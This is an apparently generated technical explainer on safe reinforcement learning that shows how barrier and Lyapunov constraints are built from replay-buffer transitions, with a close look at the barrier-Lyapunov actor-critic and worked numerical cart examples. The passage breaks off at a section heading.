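# Building control barrier and Lyapunov constraints from replay-buffer data in reinforcement learning

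## What are barrier and Lyapunov constraints, and what does a replay buffer contain?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts on a system, such as a robot or a simulated car, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. This procedure does not by itself keep the system out of danger or make it settle where its designers want it. Control theory has older tools for both. A barrier function gives evidence that a system stays inside a safe set of states, and a Lyapunov function gives evidence that it approaches a goal. In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2025) describe combining the two as the most active part of their field since 2022.

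Barrier and Lyapunov constraints both depend on the system's next state, which an engineer can calculate from a model of the system. A learner without a model has to build the constraints from its replay buffer, a record of past transitions.

### The learning problem and the buffer

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states x, a set of actions u, a reward r for each transition, and a transition probability P(x' | x, u), the chance that the system moves to state x' after action u in state x. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. Real machines often violate this assumption because their motors respond late, so engineers add recent history to the state.

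A policy π is the controller's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability distribution over actions for each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward that lies t steps ahead by γ^t, so that an endless sum of rewards stays finite. Two functions measure how good a policy is:

V(x) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from state x and following π

Q(x, u) = the same sum, but with the first action fixed at u

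V is the value function, and Q is the Q-function, which, unlike V, takes the action as an input.

Actor-critic algorithms train two things side by side: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates Q. A widely used example is soft actor-critic (SAC), which *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced and which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, refined. SAC rewards the policy for randomness as well as for success, with a weight α on the randomness, which encourages exploration. Its loop has two parts. In the first, the actor picks an action, the system moves, and the algorithm adds the transition (x, u, r, x') to the replay buffer. In the second, the algorithm draws a random batch of old transitions from the buffer and pulls the critic's estimate Q(x, u) towards the target

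r + γ [ Q(x', ũ) − α log π(ũ | x') ]

where ũ is a fresh action that the present policy chooses in x'. Then it shifts the policy towards actions that the critic scores highly.

Old data remain usable because the outcome of action u in state x does not depend on which policy chose u. SAC can therefore learn about the current policy from actions that earlier policies chose, which makes it "off-policy". On-policy methods need new samples for nearly every update. Reusing data matters most on hardware, where too many falls will break a robot. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot to walk using about 160,000 time steps, or roughly two hours in real time.

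An invented example with round numbers shows what one record looks like. A cart runs on a straight track with a wall at 10 metres and a goal at 9.5 metres. The action is a velocity, each step lasts 0.1 seconds, and the reward is minus the distance to the goal after the move. One transition might read:

(x = 9.0 m, u = 2 m/s, r = −0.3, x' = 9.2 m)

Some algorithms also store a cost. *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou, 2023) uses transitions of the form (x, u, r, c, x'), where c is the distance between the next state and the desired one, here 0.3.

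### The barrier condition

A system is safe if every trajectory that starts in the safe set stays in it, a property control theorists call forward invariance. Checking this directly would require reasoning about every trajectory the system could follow. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to avoid this with a certificate, a function that replaces the condition on trajectories with a condition on single states.

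Let h be a function of the state that is non-negative exactly on the safe set. For the cart, h(x) = 10 − x will do. The discrete-time barrier condition is

h(x') ≥ (1 − η) h(x), with 0 < η ≤ 1

In words, h may fall at each step, but by no more than the fraction η of its present value. Forward invariance follows by induction. The system starts in the safe set, so h(x₀) ≥ 0. Suppose h(x_t) ≥ 0 at some step t. Since 1 − η is not negative, h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − η) h(x_t) ≥ 0, and the next state is safe too. So every later state is safe. Chaining the inequalities gives slightly more, a floor under h at every step:

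h(x_t) ≥ (1 − η)^t h(x₀)

In *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions*, Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019) prove a more general version that replaces the fixed fraction with a function of h.

The rate η sets how quickly the system may approach the boundary. At η = 1, the condition requires only that the next state be safe. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that smaller values keep the state further from the boundary. The proof fails when η is above 1. For example, with η = 1.2 and h(x) = 1, the condition would allow h(x') = −0.2, which puts the cart twenty centimetres into the wall.

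In the stored transition above, h drops from 1.0 to 0.8. With η = 0.1, the condition requires h to be at least 0.9 after the move, so the residual is the shortfall of 0.1. The cart is safe before and after the move, but it is approaching the wall too fast. Outside the safe set, where h is negative, the same inequality with η below 1 forces h back towards zero, and Ahmadi and colleagues show that a system that satisfies it there converges to the safe set. This is useful because a learner will leave the safe set during training.

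The condition has to hold throughout the safe set. In continuous time, a check at the boundary can be enough to ensure invariance, because a moving system must pass through the boundary to leave. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that this fails in discrete time. At 2 m/s, the cart jumps from 9.9 metres to 10.1 in one step without being at 10. Wang and colleagues caution that in physical systems the discrete condition covers only the sampled instants, so behaviour between them must be addressed separately.

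A function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if, at every safe state, some available action satisfies the inequality. A particular policy may still choose actions that violate it. The velocity-controlled cart can always satisfy the inequality by stopping, so distance to the wall is a CBF. If the action were an acceleration, a cart arriving fast at 9.9 metres could not stop in time, and distance to the wall alone would not be a CBF. Wang and colleagues compute this effect for a car on a race track. As its speed rises, the set of states from which it can stay on the track shrinks inward from the edges. They say there is no universal formula for designing a CBF.

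### The Lyapunov condition

A Lyapunov function L is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. The condition mirrors the barrier condition with the inequality turned round:

L(x') ≤ (1 − β) L(x), with 0 < β < 1

Applying it t times gives L(x_t) ≤ (1 − β)^t L(x₀), so L decreases at least geometrically. With β = 0.1, L falls below a tenth of its starting value within 22 steps. If L is also at least some fixed positive multiple of the distance to the goal, the distance goes to zero too. A control Lyapunov function (CLF) is an L that some available action can always make decrease. *Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Zeng, Li and Sreenath, 2021) presents both conditions in this form, with an exponential lower bound on h and an exponential upper bound on L.

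For the cart, we can use L(x) = |9.5 − x|. The stored move reduces L from 0.5 to 0.3, which is below the ceiling of 0.45, so the action passes the Lyapunov test even though it fails the barrier test. At 9.0 metres, velocities between 0.5 and 1 m/s pass both tests.

SAC policies are random, which affects the two conditions differently. The Lyapunov argument still holds on average, because if the expected value of L shrinks by the fraction β each step, that expected value goes to zero. A condition on the average of h guarantees much less about safety, because the expected value of h can be well above zero even when one outcome in twenty is unsafe.

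### Why a limit on total cost is weaker

Most safe reinforcement learning uses a different kind of constraint. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost C for each move and limits its expected discounted total along a trajectory:

E[ C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + … ] ≤ d

Suppose each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the limit d is 1, and there is no discounting. A policy that stays safe in nine runs out of ten but spends ten steps in the unsafe region in the other has an average cost of exactly 1, so it satisfies the constraint. Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou object that the expectation over the trajectory hides violations at particular steps. Kushwaha and Biron likewise rank the CMDP constraint below pointwise safety, and distinguish both from a chance constraint, which requires the whole trajectory to be safe with at least a given probability.

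Average cost is the wrong measure for some tasks. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. A single mistake is irreversible, and safe behavior in other runs does not make up for it. They describe a "state-wise" version of the CMDP, which limits the cost of every transition. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) likewise bounds the expected cost at each state, which an ordinary CMDP does not do.

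A CMDP can enforce a per-step constraint in one special case. *FISAR* (2020) rewrites the constraint as a CMDP over a finite horizon, with a cost of 1 for any violation and 0 otherwise, no discounting, and a limit of zero. Because the total cost is never negative, an average of zero means it must be zero in practically every run. A positive limit is therefore what allows unsafe states. Even with a limit of zero, a binary cost for hitting the wall is zero at both 9.0 and 9.2 metres, so it gives the learner no signal until a crash, whereas the barrier condition already has a residual of 0.1 there.

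### What the record leaves out

With a model x' = f(x, u), a controller can compute h(f(x, u)) and L(f(x, u)) for any candidate action and choose one that satisfies both conditions. Zeng and colleagues' controllers do this at every step. Kushwaha and Biron observe that the discrete-time conditions can also be evaluated directly on transitions sampled from a buffer, without derivatives of the dynamics, as in the cart example above. But this checks only the action stored in each transition.

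Suppose the policy has since improved and would now choose 0.8 m/s at 9.0 metres. This would take the cart to 9.08 metres and satisfy both conditions, but the buffer holds only 9.2 metres, the result of choosing 2 m/s. Penalising the current policy for the stored residual would penalise it for an action that an earlier policy chose. The penalty also wouldn't improve the current policy, because training depends on how h(x') changes with the action, and a recorded x' is fixed.

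SAC avoids this difficulty for rewards because its critic takes the action as input, so the algorithm can evaluate and differentiate the critic at an untried action. A barrier function h(x) takes only the state, so the algorithm needs another way to link the current action to the next state. It can use a model that predicts the next state x', as Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou's barrier-Lyapunov actor-critic does, or a state-action certificate, which is a barrier or Lyapunov function that takes both the state and the action, as a Q-function does.

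The induction also needs the condition to hold at every state the system will pass through, but a replay buffer contains only finitely many states. The induction can fail if the condition fails at even one unsampled state, so it depends heavily on coverage, meaning how well the sampled states and actions represent those that will occur under the current policy.

### Three meanings of "model-free"

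Papers on these methods use "model-free" loosely, and the looseness matters because a model is the easiest way to supply the missing link.

In the strict sense, a model-free method uses no model of the system. SAC qualifies because it updates its critic directly from transitions and never predicts a next state. Kushwaha and Biron use the term this way, and count a method as model-based if it uses even an approximation of the system.

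The term "model-free" is also used more loosely for methods that start with no model but learn one from the buffer. Kushwaha and Biron's survey lists a 2023 method by Hejase and colleagues that trains a dynamics network together with its Lyapunov function. The underlying algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient, is a model-free, off-policy actor-critic method. Calling the whole system model-free means only that the engineer had no model beforehand. The constraints still depend on the learned model's predictions, so errors in those predictions carry over to the constraints.

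The third usage concerns operation. Once trained, a policy network maps a state to an action without using a model, even if every constraint in its training depended on one. The barrier-Lyapunov actor-critic nearly fits this description, but it still uses a model while the system runs. Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou build the constraints from a nominal model, an approximate model known before training, and their backup controller uses the same model when it takes over from a main controller that cannot meet the constraints.

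The term "black-box" can also be confusing. Zhao, He and colleagues say that one method, ISSA, needs only black-box dynamics, but it gets them from a digital twin, a simulator it can run forward to test an action before taking it. Nobody has to write down the simulator's equations, but it would still compute the outcome of choosing 0.8 m/s for the cart at 9.0 metres, which the replay buffer cannot provide.

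## How does the barrier-Lyapunov actor-critic turn stored transitions into constraints?

For each state it takes from the replay buffer, the barrier-Lyapunov actor-critic (BLAC) draws a new action from the current policy and predicts the next state using the nominal model and a learned correction to it. It then checks this predicted state, rather than the next state recorded in the buffer, against the barrier and Lyapunov conditions. In their abstract, however, Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou mention only the data sampled from the buffer.

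Several earlier methods corrected the controller's actions one at a time. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) paired a model-free learner with a model-based barrier controller that keeps the system safe with high probability during learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021) added a safety layer that finds an acceptable action by solving a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem.

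Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou object that filtering every action can make the motion jerky. BLAC instead puts the conditions into the training objective, so the policy network learns to choose actions that meet them. Nothing routinely checks the policy's action before the system executes it, however, so training can include violations that a filter would have blocked. Kushwaha and Biron note that such methods depend on learning certificates reliably from samples. BLAC faces this difficulty only with the Lyapunov function, because an engineer writes the barrier functions by hand.

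### From a stored state to a residual

At each time step under its main controller, BLAC draws a random batch D from the buffer. For each transition (x, u, r, c, x') in the batch, it builds the constraints as follows.

1. Keep the state x and set aside the stored action u.
2. Draw an action from the current policy, ũ = tanh(μ(x) + σ(x)ξ), where the policy network outputs μ and σ, and ξ is random noise. This formula makes the action a differentiable function of the network's parameters θ.
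3. Predict the next state, x̂' = f(x) + g(x)ũ + d̂(x). Here f and g are the nominal model and d̂ is a learned correction.
4. Compute the residuals of the two conditions:

R_h = ReLU[ (1 − η) h(x) − h(x̂') ]

R_L = ReLU[ L(x̂') − (1 − β) L(x) ]

ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and zero otherwise, so an action that meets a condition by a wide margin scores zero, the same as one that only just meets it. With several obstacles, there are several barrier functions, each with its own residual.

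To see why the stored next state will not do, move the wall in the earlier cart example to 1 metre and the goal to 0.95 metres. The model is x' = x + 0.1u, the barrier function is h(x) = 1 − x, and η is 0.2. One stored transition has the cart at 0.9 metres, backing away from the wall at 0.5 m/s:

(x = 0.9, u = −0.5, x' = 0.85)

At 0.9 metres, h is 0.1, so the barrier condition requires h to be at least 0.08 after the move. The stored action gives h = 0.15, which satisfies the condition. Suppose the policy has since learned to head for the goal and would now choose +0.5 m/s. The model predicts x̂' = 0.95, where h is 0.05, so the current action falls short by 0.03. A constraint built from the stored next state would have a residual of zero even though the current policy violates the condition at this state.

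The policy also needs to know which way to change. For velocities above 0.2 m/s the residual is

R_h = 0.1ũ − 0.02

so its gradient with respect to the action is 0.1. Slowing down by 0.1 m/s reduces the residual by 0.01, and at 0.2 m/s the residual reaches zero. The 0.1 comes from the model, in which each extra metre per second carries the cart 0.1 metres further in one step. In general, wherever the residual is positive,

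∂R_h/∂ũ = −∇h(x̂') · g(x)

where ∇h is the gradient of the barrier function. BLAC therefore uses the model twice, once to find the size of the violation and again to find the direction that reduces it.

The results are reversed for the Lyapunov condition. With L as the distance to the goal and β = 0.1, the stored action fails because it raises L from 0.05 to 0.10, while the current action passes because it reduces L to zero. Velocities between 0.05 and 0.2 m/s satisfy both conditions.

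The batch will also contain unsafe states from early in training, and BLAC applies the same test to them. At 1.05 metres, h is −0.05 and the condition requires h to be at least −0.04 after the move, so the policy must back away at 0.1 m/s or faster. Recorded crashes therefore remain useful after the policy that caused them has been updated.

BLAC takes the positive part of the residual before averaging over the policy's random actions. A policy centred on 0.2 m/s, with some actions a little above and some below, meets the condition on average but still has a positive expected residual. The expected residual reaches zero only if practically every action the policy might draw meets the condition, which avoids the weakness of a constraint on the average of h.

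### The nominal model and its correction

Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou assume that the true system has the form

x' = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x)

This form is "control-affine", meaning that for a given state, the next state changes linearly with the action. The term d covers what the nominal model leaves out, such as a slope that slows a vehicle.

The stored next state is useful for learning d. Rearranging the equation turns any recorded transition into one measurement:

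d(x) = x' − f(x) − g(x)u

Suppose the stored transition above had ended at 0.86 metres instead of the 0.85 that the nominal model predicts. The measured d is then 0.01. The stored action is the right one to use when calculating d, because it produced the stored next state. Adding d to the prediction for the current action moves x̂' from 0.95 to 0.96 and raises the residual from 0.03 to 0.04.

BLAC fits these measurements with a Gaussian process, a regression method that gives a best estimate (the mean) and a measure of its uncertainty (the variance) at every state. Cheng and colleagues used a similar one. Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate, so BLAC stops updating its own after a certain number of episodes. If the policy later reaches unfamiliar states, the correction there relies on old data.

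The policy's constraints use only the mean, whereas the backup controller also uses the variance. Without the variance, the policy's constraints have no safety margin. If the estimate is equally likely to err in either direction, a policy that only just meets the predicted condition will violate the real one about half the time.

Experiments with a related method suggest that this matters most at the start of training. *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2022) tested barrier constraints that used a Gaussian process on a simulated unicycle on slippery ground. Violations declined during training as the Gaussian process's estimate improved. The paper attributes the early violations to error bounds that were too small. BLAC's policy constraints have no error bound, so they are exposed to the same problem.

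The correction is also limited because d depends on the state and not on the action. It can fix errors in the system's drift but not in how strongly the system responds to control. Suppose the engineer believes that each metre per second moves the cart 0.05 metres per step, but the true figure is 0.1. For the stored action, the nominal model predicts 0.875 metres and the recorded position is 0.85, so the Gaussian process learns a correction of −0.025. For the current action of +0.5 m/s, the corrected model predicts 0.9 + 0.025 − 0.025 = 0.90 metres, where h is 0.10, so the action passes. The cart actually reaches 0.95 metres and fails the constraint by 0.03.

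More varied data would help only partly. If the buffer also contained a move at +0.5 m/s from the same place, the two measurements would be −0.025 and +0.025, and the estimate would be near zero. BLAC would then compute a residual of 0.005 instead of 0.03. The gradient would still be half its true size, because it comes from g.

### Training the Lyapunov function

The barrier functions are fixed before training, but BLAC learns its Lyapunov function from the buffer. It defines L as the expected discounted sum of the distance cost c under the current policy π:

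L_π(x) = E[ c₀ + γ_c c₁ + γ_c² c₂ + … ]

This is a value function with distance in place of reward, and γ_c is its discount factor. The function is large when the policy will spend a long time far from the goal. Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou choose it because a lemma from earlier work by Han and colleagues links a steady fall in the average of L_π to stability in mean cost, meaning the expected distance from the goal tends to zero.

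A neural network L_ν approximates L_π. Its loss is

J_L = average over D of [ c + γ_c L_targ(x') − L_ν(x) ]²

The target network, L_targ, is a second copy of the L_ν network. Minimizing the loss moves L_ν(x) towards the stored cost plus L_targ's discounted estimate at the stored next state. A ReLU on the output can keep L_ν from going negative.

This loss includes neither a model nor an action. The stored cost and next state result from an action that an earlier policy chose, so the network learns partly about earlier policies. In the cart example, the stored action leaves the cart 0.10 metres from the goal, while the current policy's action would bring it to the goal. With γ_c set to zero for simplicity, the loss pulls L_ν(0.9) towards 0.10, although the correct value for the current policy is zero. SAC's critic avoids this problem because it takes the action as an input.

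The mismatch is likely to be largest while the policy is changing fast, and should shrink as the policy settles and recent transitions fill the buffer. A network that takes the action as an input would avoid the mismatch. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2025) mention this option for the Lyapunov network in *NLBAC*, the successor to BLAC.

The Lyapunov constraint then evaluates the learned function at the predicted state, L_ν(x̂'). It therefore depends on both the buffer, which determines L_ν, and the model, which predicts the state x̂' that the current action would lead to.

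### Updating the policy

BLAC averages each residual over the batch, giving m_i for barrier i and m_L for the Lyapunov residual. It then seeks to maximise the usual SAC objective V, subject to every m_i and m_L being zero. Since no residual is negative, an average of zero means that every residual in the batch is zero.

To solve this problem, BLAC uses the augmented Lagrangian method, which turns the constraints into penalties. The policy's parameters θ descend the gradient of

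−V + Σ_i [ λ_i m_i + (ρ_i/2) m_i² ] + ζ m_L + (ρ_ζ/2) m_L²

The multipliers λ_i and ζ weight the linear penalties, and the coefficients ρ_i and ρ_ζ weight the squared ones. For one barrier with a violation of size m, the gradient of the penalty terms is (λ + ρm) times the gradient of m. In the policy update, λ builds up over time, while ρm changes immediately with the size of the violation.

Suppose a batch contains only the state at 0.9 metres, and the critic's score rises by 0.2 for each extra metre per second. The residual is 0.03 and its gradient is 0.1. With λ = 1 and ρ = 10, the weight is 1 + 10 × 0.03 = 1.3, so the penalty pushes the velocity down with a strength of 0.13. The reward pushes it up with a strength of 0.2, so the velocity still rises. As λ and ρ grow, the weight passes 2 and the penalty becomes stronger than the reward. Once λ alone exceeds 2, the policy settles at 0.2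 m/s, the fastest velocity the barrier condition allows.

A full augmented Lagrangian method would find the best policy for the current multipliers before changing them. Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou consider this too hard in reinforcement learning, so BLAC takes small steps instead. It updates the Lyapunov network and the critics, then the policy and the weight on randomness, then the multipliers. Each multiplier rises by a learning rate times the average residual, which is the multiplier's gradient. Finally, BLAC multiplies the squared-penalty coefficients by a fixed factor greater than 1 and updates the Gaussian process.

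The averages are never negative, so the multipliers never decrease. This does little harm where the policy can meet both conditions, because a zero residual gives a zero penalty at any weight. Where the conditions conflict, at least one residual stays positive, and its penalty keeps growing without producing an acceptable action. BLAC has a backup controller for such cases.

The squared term also distinguishes this procedure from the primal-dual update that many constrained methods use, which adjusts only the multipliers. Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou say that the primal-dual update's learning rates can be hard to tune. BLAC still has a separate learning rate for its multipliers. In NLBAC, Zhao, Miao and colleagues removed it by using the penalty coefficient as the step size.

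### Averages and sums

BLAC averages the residuals over the batch, which makes a rare violation very small when the batch is a realistic size. Suppose 255 of 256 sampled states satisfy the barrier condition and one has a residual of 0.03. The average residual is 0.03/256, or about 0.00012, while the sum, which NLBAC uses, is still 0.03.

Both quantities are zero for exactly the same policies, so switching from one to the other changes the size of the constraint's gradient but not which policies satisfy the constraint. Both algorithms average the reward objective over the batch, so each state's reward gradient is scaled by 1/256. BLAC scales that state's barrier gradient by the same factor, so λ still needs to reach 2 to balance a reward gradient of 0.2.

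But λ grows in proportion to the average residual. With a hypothetical learning rate of 0.001, this violation would raise λ by roughly 0.0000001 per update, so most of the weight has to come from the squared term. ρ has to grow to about 17,000 for that term alone to produce a weight of 2. If the algorithm sums the residuals but still averages the reward, a ρ of about 0.26 is enough.

A large enough coefficient would make up the difference, and BLAC's coefficients grow at every update. For example, if the growth factor were 1.001, a coefficient that starts at 1 would pass 17,000 after about 9,700 updates. So averaging mainly delays the response to rare violations. Summing makes the strength of the constraints depend on the batch size, since doubling the batch would roughly double the sum for a policy that violates the condition equally often.

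Neither the average nor the sum gives extra weight to the worst state. In both, one residual of 0.03 counts the same as thirty residuals of 0.001. Counting them equally may be a poor choice for a robot that can survive thirty small violations but not one collision.

The order of ReLU and averaging matters more than the choice between average and sum. If one state in a batch of 256 has a shortfall of 0.03 and the other 255 each have a margin of 0.01, averaging the signed values first would hide the shortfall, and the constraint would appear satisfied. Applying ReLU first gives an average violation of 0.00012. *Stable and Safe Human-aligned Reinforcement Learning through Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2024), an intermediate version between BLAC and NLBAC, defines its constraints as limits on the signed averages. Its implementation, however, applies ReLU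 to each sampled state before averaging, which is stricter than the formal problem requires.

### What the buffer supplies

The table shows which parts of BLAC come from stored transitions and which an engineer or another part of the algorithm must provide.

| Part of the algorithm | Source |
|---|---|
| States at which BLAC tests the constraints | Replay buffer |
| Costs and next states for training the Lyapunov network | Replay buffer |
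| Actions, rewards and next states for training the critics | Replay buffer |
| Measurements of the model's error, d | Recorded transitions combined with the nominal model |
| Actions that BLAC tests | Current policy |
| Next states at which BLAC evaluates h and L | Nominal model plus Gaussian process |
| Barrier functions, one per safety requirement | Engineer, before training |
| Desired state and the rates η and β | Engineer, before training |

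The buffer therefore determines where BLAC applies the barrier constraint, but it doesn't provide the barrier function or the effect of the action. The buffer also determines where BLAC applies the Lyapunov constraint, and in that case its data influence L as well.

In BLAC's published pseudocode, the buffer also leaves out the backup controller's steps, because the algorithm stores transitions only when the main controller is acting. Yet these steps occur in the situations the main controller handled badly.

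### The unicycle and the five cars

Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou tested BLAC in two simulations, adapted from Cheng and colleagues and from Emam and colleagues. The three researchers built custom environments because BLAC requires knowledge of the model.

In one simulation, a unicycle has to reach a destination without hitting obstacles. Its state is its position and heading, and its actions are a forward speed and a turning rate. The nominal model leaves out a disturbance that changes the unicycle's forward speed by up to 0.1, depending on the heading, much as a slope would.

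The barrier functions measure the distance from each obstacle to a point slightly ahead of the vehicle, not to the vehicle itself. Turning does not change the vehicle's position within the same step, but it moves the point ahead to one side, so the residual has a gradient with respect to both actions.

The other simulation has five cars in a line on a straight road. The algorithm controls the velocity of the fourth car, which should stay between 9 and 10 units behind the third without getting too close to the third or the fifth. The leading car keeps changing speed. The fifth car brakes when it comes within 13 units of the third, but it doesn't react to the fourth. When the fifth car is 13 units behind the third and the fourth is in the middle of its target range, the fourth has only 3.5 units of space behind it. The four other cars respond 10 per cent more strongly to their acceleration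 commands in the simulation than in the nominal model.

Neither task tests the method with an error in the model of how the controlled system responds to actions. The unicycle's disturbance depends only on its heading, and the nominal model of the fourth car is exact. In both tasks g is correct, so the state-only correction has the right form and the gradients of the barrier residuals contain no error from g.

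The experiments compared BLAC with four outside baselines and with the barrier actor-critic (BAC), which is BLAC without its Lyapunov constraint. The outside baselines were the Lyapunov-based actor-critic (LAC) of Han and colleagues, which is designed for stability; constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the size of each policy change; and Lagrangian versions of the standard algorithms PPO and TRPO. The published curves show the mean and standard deviation over ten random seeds.

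On the unicycle task, BLAC reached a high cumulative reward in fewer episodes than the baselines, and its reward fluctuated less afterwards. It also had far fewer safety violations than the four outside baselines. On the car task, it had the highest reward throughout. Violations fell quickly to zero for both BLAC and BAC, with no large fluctuations afterwards. Some early violations are expected from a method that trains the policy to respect a barrier without checking each action.

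The comparison with BAC is the most informative because BAC differs from the barrier-Lyapunov actor-critic only in lacking the Lyapunov constraint. In the car task, removing that constraint left the safety curve much the same but lowered the reward. This supports the intended design, in which the barriers maintain safety and the Lyapunov constraint promotes progress towards the goal.

However, reward is only a proxy for stability. It is a fairly good one on the unicycle task, where most of the reward is 30 times the reduction in distance to the destination at each step. These reductions sum to the total reduction in distance, so a high score means that the vehicle ended near its destination. In the car task, the reward includes a bonus of 1.5 for every step spent in the target range, so it mainly measures time in that range. A car that wandered between 9 and 10 units without settling at the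 desired 9.5 would still receive every bonus.

A larger weakness of the safety comparison is that none of the four outside baselines had the nominal model or the barrier functions. BLAC could calculate in advance that an action would bring the vehicle too close to an obstacle, while the baselines had to learn this from experience. The results show that a model and hand-written barriers together prevent many violations, but not how much of the benefit comes from the way BLAC builds its constraints.

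The comparison was closer in the work that BLAC took its tasks from, where Emam and colleagues gave both of their baselines a barrier-based safety layer. The version of their method that did not train on model-generated data did only slightly better than those baselines in the easier of the two environments. The successor paper also includes Emam and colleagues' method as a baseline. Zhao, Miao and colleagues report an average safety cost of 0.00 for both that method and NLBAC over the last 50 episodes of the unicycle and car tasks, although NLBAC earned more reward. On tasks of this difficulty, a model and good barriers seem to be enough for safety by the end of training, whether they are used in a filter or in the training objective.

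### The limits of the method

Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou name three limitations. The engineer has to define the barrier functions before learning starts, and valid ones can be hard to construct for real systems. The method needs a control-affine model. Both test tasks have barrier functions of relative degree 1, so an action affects the barrier's value at the next step. They also suggest comparing BLAC with controllers that compute actions by model-based optimal control, which their experiments do not include.

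The restriction to relative degree 1 follows from the way BLAC obtains its gradient. Suppose the cart's action is an acceleration a instead of a velocity, with the simple model

x' = x + 0.1v

v' = v + 0.1a

The next position depends on the present velocity v but not on a. At 0.9 metres and 0.5 m/s, the predicted position is 0.95 metres and the residual is 0.03 for every action. The residual's gradient with respect to a is therefore zero, so even a very large penalty doesn't push the policy to brake. Braking affects the position only one step after that.

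One remedy is to predict further ahead. In NLBAC, Zhao, Miao and colleagues use as many predicted states as the relative degree requires, which is two in a version of the car task where the action is an acceleration. The later predictions start from earlier ones, so model errors can build up with each extra step.

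## How can a stability constraint be computed from stored transitions without a model?

The barrier-Lyapunov actor-critic needs a model because its Lyapunov function takes only the state as input. A state-action certificate L(x, u) also takes the action, so an algorithm can evaluate it at the stored state and action, and again at the stored next state with the current policy's action.

### Testing the policy one step later

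For a stored transition (x, u, x'), the decrease condition becomes

L(x', π(x')) ≤ (1 − β) L(x, u)

where π(x') is the action the current policy would choose in x'. The buffer supplies x, u and x', the policy network supplies π(x'), and the certificate network supplies both values of L. None of this requires a model.

The transition is valid whichever policy chose u, just as it is for training SAC's critic. The current policy is used only to choose the action at the recorded next state x', in the term L(x', π(x')). When the policy changes, the algorithm recomputes that term and keeps the stored transition unchanged.

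Take the cart from the previous section, with its goal at 0.95 metres and a stored move that backed away from it:

(x = 0.9, u = −0.5, x' = 0.85)

Let L(x, u) be the distance from the goal after the move, so L(0.9, −0.5) = 0.10. A learner would have to learn this function from data, but we use the exact formula here so that the numbers are easy to check. Suppose the current policy halves the distance at every step. At 0.85 metres it would choose +0.5 m/s and reach 0.90 metres, so L(0.85, π(0.85)) = 0.05. With β = 0.1, the condition requires a value of at most 0.09, so the policy satisfies it.

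It passes even though the stored action was bad, because L(x, u) already includes the harm from that action and the condition tests whether the current policy improves the situation afterward. A policy that kept backing away at 0.5 m/s would have a value of 0.15 and fail.

The certificate's slope with respect to the action also shows which way to change the policy. At 0.85 metres, each extra 0.1 m/s towards the goal lowers L by 0.01. The barrier-Lyapunov actor-critic gets the corresponding slope from its model. Without a model, the certificate network has to learn the slope from the buffer, which is possible only if the buffer contains different actions taken in similar states.

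The constraint has to compare a Lyapunov function's values at two consecutive states, and each record in the buffer contains a state and its successor. Torraca Neto, Capron and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov-Based Constraints for Control of an Unstable Reactor*, use −Q as a Lyapunov function and add penalties to three off-policy algorithms, including SAC. They say that random sampling from a buffer complicates time derivatives because the samples have no temporal order. Their "time derivative" instead compares the critic's values for one batch before and after a gradient step, so it measures how the critic changes during training, not how the reactor moves. The penalised controllers overshot less in simulation, but that isn't evidence that a Lyapunov function fell along the reactor's path.

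### Why the buffer needs the current policy's own actions

Suppose the decrease condition holds for every pair (x, u). Then it holds in particular for u = π(x), and x' is then the next state on the current policy's own path. Writing ℓ(x) for L(x, π(x)), the condition becomes

ℓ(x') ≤ (1 − β) ℓ(x)

This is the ordinary Lyapunov condition for a function of the state, so ℓ(x_t) ≤ (1 − β)^t ℓ(x₀) along the path. For a random policy, ℓ(x) is the average of L(x, u) over the policy's actions, and the average falls at the same rate.

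The proof uses only the pairs in which u = π(x). A buffer filled by earlier policies may contain very few of them, so the condition can hold at every stored pair while the current policy fails.

For example, suppose the cart's policy halves the distance everywhere except at 0.925 metres, where a badly trained network backs away at 0.75 m/s. Starting from 0.85 metres, the cart moves to 0.90, then 0.925, then back to 0.85, and repeats this cycle forever. The stored transition above still passes because it tests the policy only at 0.85 metres, where the policy still halves the distance. The pair (0.9, +0.25), which uses the current policy's own action at 0.9 metres, exposes the fault. It leads to 0.925 metres, and L rises from 0.025 to 0.10.

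An algorithm that keeps running its current policy will soon store that transition, but a fixed data set may not contain it. Even once the transition is stored, the algorithm may rarely sample it. After 1,000 steps with a new policy, only 1,000 transitions in a buffer of a million are new, so fewer than one in four batches of 256 would include any of them.

### The Lyapunov actor-critic

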